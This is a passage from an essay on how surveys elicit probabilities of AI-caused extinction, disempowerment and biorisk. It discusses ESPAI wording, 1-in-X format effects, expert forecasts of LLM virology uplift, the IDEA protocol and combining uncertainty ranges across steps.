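| Future AI advances | 1,321 | 5% | 47% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI systems | 661 | 10% | 51% |
| Future AI advances, within the next 100 years | 655 | 5% | 41% |

Losing control of AI is only one of the ways that AI advances could cause the outcome, so its probability can't be higher than the probability for AI advances in general. Yet its median is twice as high. The inconsistency is less serious than it looks, because the shares who gave at least 10% differ by only four percentage points, which could be chance with groups of this size. The medians differ so much because many people answer in round numbers. When about half of a group says 10% or more and the next common answer down is 5%, a few people can move the median from one to the other.

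The survey also asked all 2,778 respondents a fourth question, which 2,704 answered. Respondents had to assume that HLMI will exist and divide 100% among five outcomes for humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". The median for the worst outcome was again 5%, and 38% of people gave it at least 10%. These four answers are close together compared with the decades that wording adds to ESPAI's timelines.

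Katja Grace writes in AI Impacts' FAQ that her team wanted the question to include outcomes that are effectively the end of humanity even if some people survive. Nobody knows how much of the 5% is for literal extinction, so calling the result a "risk of extinction" can mislead. Grace sees some evidence that the share is low, since some respondents wrote in other risks and AI researchers often seem more worried about those.

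"Disempowerment" is also open to interpretation. Suppose AI systems permanently make every important decision, and people live long and comfortable lives. One respondent may count this as severe disempowerment and another may not. If both give this outcome a 15% chance and extinction a 1% chance, they will put the combined risk of extinction or severe disempowerment at 16% and 1%, although they expect the same future. Asking for ranges can't fix this, because the second respondent would still report a low range. Her answer differs because she interprets the word differently, not because she is more or less uncertain about AI. Separate questions about extinction and loss of control would remove the discrepancy.

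Public debate has the same problem on a larger scale. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) describes "doom" as a catch-all for several routes to catastrophe, and reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave a 25% chance to things going "really, really badly". That phrase could include many outcomes that ESPAI's wording leaves out.

The computer scientist Thomas Dietterich read the questions and declined to take part, complaining that many of them take the perspective of people who believe in existential risk, according to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. Grace's best evidence against this is that respondents who had thought "a little" or "very little" about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines also gave a median of 5%. So committed worriers aren't producing the figure, but it could still be too high if reading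 the question makes extinction seem more plausible to everyone.

### Five percent or one in 15 million

The most striking evidence against such numbers comes from a survey of the public. Karger's team recruited 912 college graduates online and surveyed them alongside the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. When asked for percentages, the graduates gave a median of 5% for human extinction by 2100 and 2% for extinction caused by AI, which put them between the tournament's superforecasters and its experts.

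The team then went back to the same people and showed them ten examples of known probabilities. For example, a fair coin lands tails 1 time in 2, lightning kills 1 person in 300,000, and 1 newborn in 10 million becomes president of the United States. This time, participants gave their estimates by filling in X in a "1-in-X chance".

| Extinction by 2100 | Percentage question | "1 in X" with examples | Ratio |
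|---|---|---|---|
| From any cause | 5% | 1 in 15 million | 750,000 |
| Caused by AI | 2% | 1 in 30 million | 600,000 |

The experiment changed the response format and added examples at the same time, so it can't show which mattered more. *Experimental tests of risk ladders in the elicitation of perceived likelihood* (Persoskie and Downs, 2015) suggests that both affect people's estimates. In its three experiments on everyday hazards, people gave very different estimates on a "1 in x" scale and an "x in 100,000" scale, whether or not they saw comparison risks. The comparison risks reduced gross overestimates of rare events but did not make people's numbers agree better with their other ratings of the same risks.

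The direction also makes sense, because people find "1 in 200" bigger and more alarming than "5 in 1000", according to *The 1-in-X Effect*. Someone who wants to say "very unlikely" would therefore need a larger X to make the chance feel small enough.

One of Grace's replies on behalf of ESPAI is that someone who believes 0.0001% and thinks she must enter a whole number would write 0% or 1%, not 5%. This is reasonable, but people in Karger's survey seem to have given answers like 5% when they believed the chance was far smaller. Karger also recalls an interview in which Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself an optimist about AI causing extinction and put the chance at about 15%. Some people apparently use a percentage in the teens to mean "not very likely".

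Her argument from the other answers is stronger. She asks what 10% and 50% mean if 5% really means less than 1%. Suppose everyone who gave less than 10% on the general question meant zero. The median would fall to zero, but the mean would still be at least 4.7%, because 47% of respondents gave at least 10%. The mean could be close to one in a million only if the high answers were mistakes too.

Grace also points out that researchers who have thought a lot about the social effects of advanced AI give similar or somewhat higher probabilities than the rest. If careful thought led people to very low probabilities, she would expect this group to give lower ones. This is weak evidence, since people who find the risk plausible are more likely to spend time thinking about it.

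Finally, she says that nobody has seen an effect this extreme elsewhere, and that the lower answers may not be more reliable. The older experiments also found strong format effects, but they don't show that such effects reach six orders of magnitude. She is right about reliability. When Karger's team removed the rarest examples, several participants picked the lowest probability still on the list. They may have meant "as unlikely as anything you can name", in which case one in 30 million is no more a considered estimate than 2% is.

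Research on ordinary risks can't show which of the two numbers is more accurate either. *Judged Frequency of Lethal Events* (Lichtenstein, Slovic and colleagues, 1978) found that people overestimate how often rare causes kill. That would be a reason to lower the 2% if AI extinction were known to be unlikely, but its likelihood is what is in dispute.

When Karger gave the interview in September 2024, his team had not yet tried the format on experts or superforecasters. He expected to learn most from questions with known answers, such as the chance that an American dies from a bee sting. Ranges would be useful in such a test because they could be checked against official statistics. They offer little protection when the question is about extinction. Someone who answers 2% might add a range of 0.5% to 5%, and its lower end is still 150,000 times as high as one in 30 million.

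### A forecast whose condition came true

Catastrophe forecasts are easier to check when experts say what would change them. In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025) asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters how likely a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people would be in 2028, with and without large language models having various abilities.

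The median expert put the risk at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI matched a top team of virologists on a test about troubleshooting laboratory experiments. Together, these figures imply at most about a 20% chance that AI would have this ability in time, because 20% of 1.5% is already 0.3%, even if there is no risk without the ability. This limit is approximate because each figure is a median over people. It is consistent with most participants' expectation that AI would reach that level only after 2030.

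The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reports that OpenAI's o3 model already had this ability by April 2025. Most participants had therefore forecast it at least five years too late, and by the median expert's own figures, the risk in 2028 should now be five times as high.

The 1.5% estimate remains almost untestable, because 2028 has a 98.5% chance of passing without such an epidemic if that estimate is right and a 99.7% chance if the 0.3% estimate is right. At a constant rate, 1.5% means an epidemic about every 67 years and 0.3% means one about every 333 years.

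Researchers can check whether experts' forecasts change as the experts said they would. After o3's result, the institute surveyed a different group of 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, reports a median forecast of 0.3% for 2028, not the 1.5% that the earlier group had predicted if AI achieved such a result, although the new definition also counted outbreaks that cause $1 trillion in damage. Perhaps the new group never shared the earlier group's views, or didn't know about o3. Some may have been counting on safeguards. In the earlier study, the median expert thought that protections against misuse of AI models, together with screening of orders for synthetic DNA, could reduce a risk of 1.25% to 0.4%.

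Parry and colleagues also had a result to test. The nonprofit Active Site gave 153 novices eight weeks to complete three basic laboratory tasks, using either the internet alone or the internet and mid-2025 language models.

| Novices who completed all three tasks | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Internet only | 12% | 6.6% |
| Internet and language models | 27% | 5.2% |

The results correspond to about five people and four people, so they are rough, but 27% was clearly too high. The virologists did worst, with a median of 40% for the novices who had language models, and the superforecasters did best with 16%. Forecasters in these two studies thus erred in opposite directions. They expected AI to do well on virology tests much later than it did, and they expected it to help beginners in the laboratory more than it did. (The trial says little about current models, which are far stronger.)

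After learning the result, 65 of the forecasters answered again. Twenty-six lowered their estimate of the outbreak risk, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it, and the median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. The shift after this one piece of evidence was tiny compared with the forecasters' disagreement in the first survey, when the middle half of estimates ranged from 0.005% to 1%, a factor of 200. The estimates were closer together the second time, but the forecasters had also seen each other's answers, which may have drawn the estimates together without making them more accurate.

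### Talking it over, then dividing it up

The IDEA protocol turns this kind of exchange into a procedure. The letters stand for investigate, discuss, estimate and aggregate:

1. Each expert studies the question and privately gives a lowest plausible probability, a highest and a best estimate.
2. A facilitator shows the group everyone's answers without names, and the experts compare their reasons and evidence.
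3. Each expert privately answers again.
4. The analyst combines the second answers, usually with a plain average.

The Great Barrier Reef forecasters in the study by Hemming and colleagues followed this protocol. They were forecasting quantities, so they also stated how confident they were in their bounds. The protocol normally omits this confidence level for a one-off event, because "80% sure that the probability is between 1% and 20%" is a probability of a probability. As in the four-step procedure, the bounds mainly serve to improve the best estimate.

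The discussion may be more useful than the bounds. Two experts who understand "disempowerment" differently would probably find out within minutes of talking, but no analyst could discover it from their numbers. Discussion doesn't reliably produce agreement, though. In the 2022 tournament, experts and superforecasters had four months and a financial incentive to persuade each other, and Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, found that neither group materially changed the other's views. On extinction from AI, the experts' forecast fell from 6% to 3% and the superforecasters' from 0.5% to 0.38%, so the experts' was still about eight times higher.

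Dividing the risk into steps can at least show where people disagree. METR and the Forecasting Research Institute asked eight AI forecasting experts and ten superforecasters about one such step, a threefold acceleration of AI progress before 2029. The experts gave it a 20% chance and the superforecasters 8%. Their estimates would be similar if AI outperformed people on open-ended research projects lasting a month, at 20.5% for the experts and 18% for the superforecasters.

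They remained far apart on what would follow. For extreme events such as a disaster on the scale of COVID-19 or a halving of world energy use in one year, the experts' medians were all above 18% and the superforecasters' all below 0.5%. Assuming a threefold or even tenfold acceleration didn't close the gap. Individuals differed by several orders of magnitude on several questions, so with 18 people the medians are fragile. Still, the pilot suggests that these groups disagree less about what AI will be able to do than about how it will affect the world. In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) used interviews with 21 AI experts and three superforecasters to search systematically for such dividing questions, and found 75.

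### Multiplying three ranges

An analyst can combine this with the IDEA format by asking for a lowest, best and highest value at each step. Suppose the laundry researcher gives the answers below. For each step, she assumes that the steps above it have happened, and she is 80% confident that her range contains the estimate she would give after much more study.

| Step | Lowest | Best | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
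| Labs build HLMI by 2050 | 40% | 60% | 90% |
| People lose control of it | 4% | 12% | 36% |
| The loss is severe and permanent | 20% | 40% | 80% |
| All three (product) | 0.3% | 2.9% | 26% |

The bottom row is too wide for an 80% range if her errors on the three steps are unrelated. She would have to be too high on everything, or too low on everything, to end up at either end. Her ranges extend from the best value by factors of 1.5, 3 and 2. If her uncertainty follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the analyst adds the squares of the logarithms:

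$$\sqrt{(\ln 1.5)^2+(\ln 3)^2+(\ln 2)^2}\approx 1.36,\qquad e^{1.36}\approx 3.9.$$

The 80% range for the overall chance then runs from 2.9% divided by 3.9 to 2.9% multiplied by 3.9, or about 0.7% to 11%. If the errors are linked, for example because she misjudges how controllable AI is and this affects both later steps, the right range is somewhere between this one and the one in the bottom row.

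She can also use the ranges to decide which step to study. Loss of control accounts for about two thirds of the sum under the square root. If she could settle that step at 12%, the overall range would shrink to 1.3% to 6.4%. Settling the date of HLMI instead would hardly change the range.

Ranges can also change the single number. If 60%, 12% and 40% are the middles of the expert's ranges, her average probability of the catastrophe is about 5%, not the 2.9% found by multiplying them, because the high values lie further from the middle than the low ones. An official weighing costs and benefits should use the 5%. But if she had already averaged over her doubts when she gave those three numbers, 2.9% is right and the correction would count her doubts twice. So the survey has to define "best" as either the middle of her range or the probability she would act on.

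Splitting a risk into steps has its own bias, toward estimates that are too low. Multiplying the probabilities of the steps gives the chance of only one route to catastrophe and leaves out the others. People also rarely give a step 99%, even when it follows almost automatically from the one before. Ten steps at 80% each multiply to about 11%, even if the steps aren't really separate.
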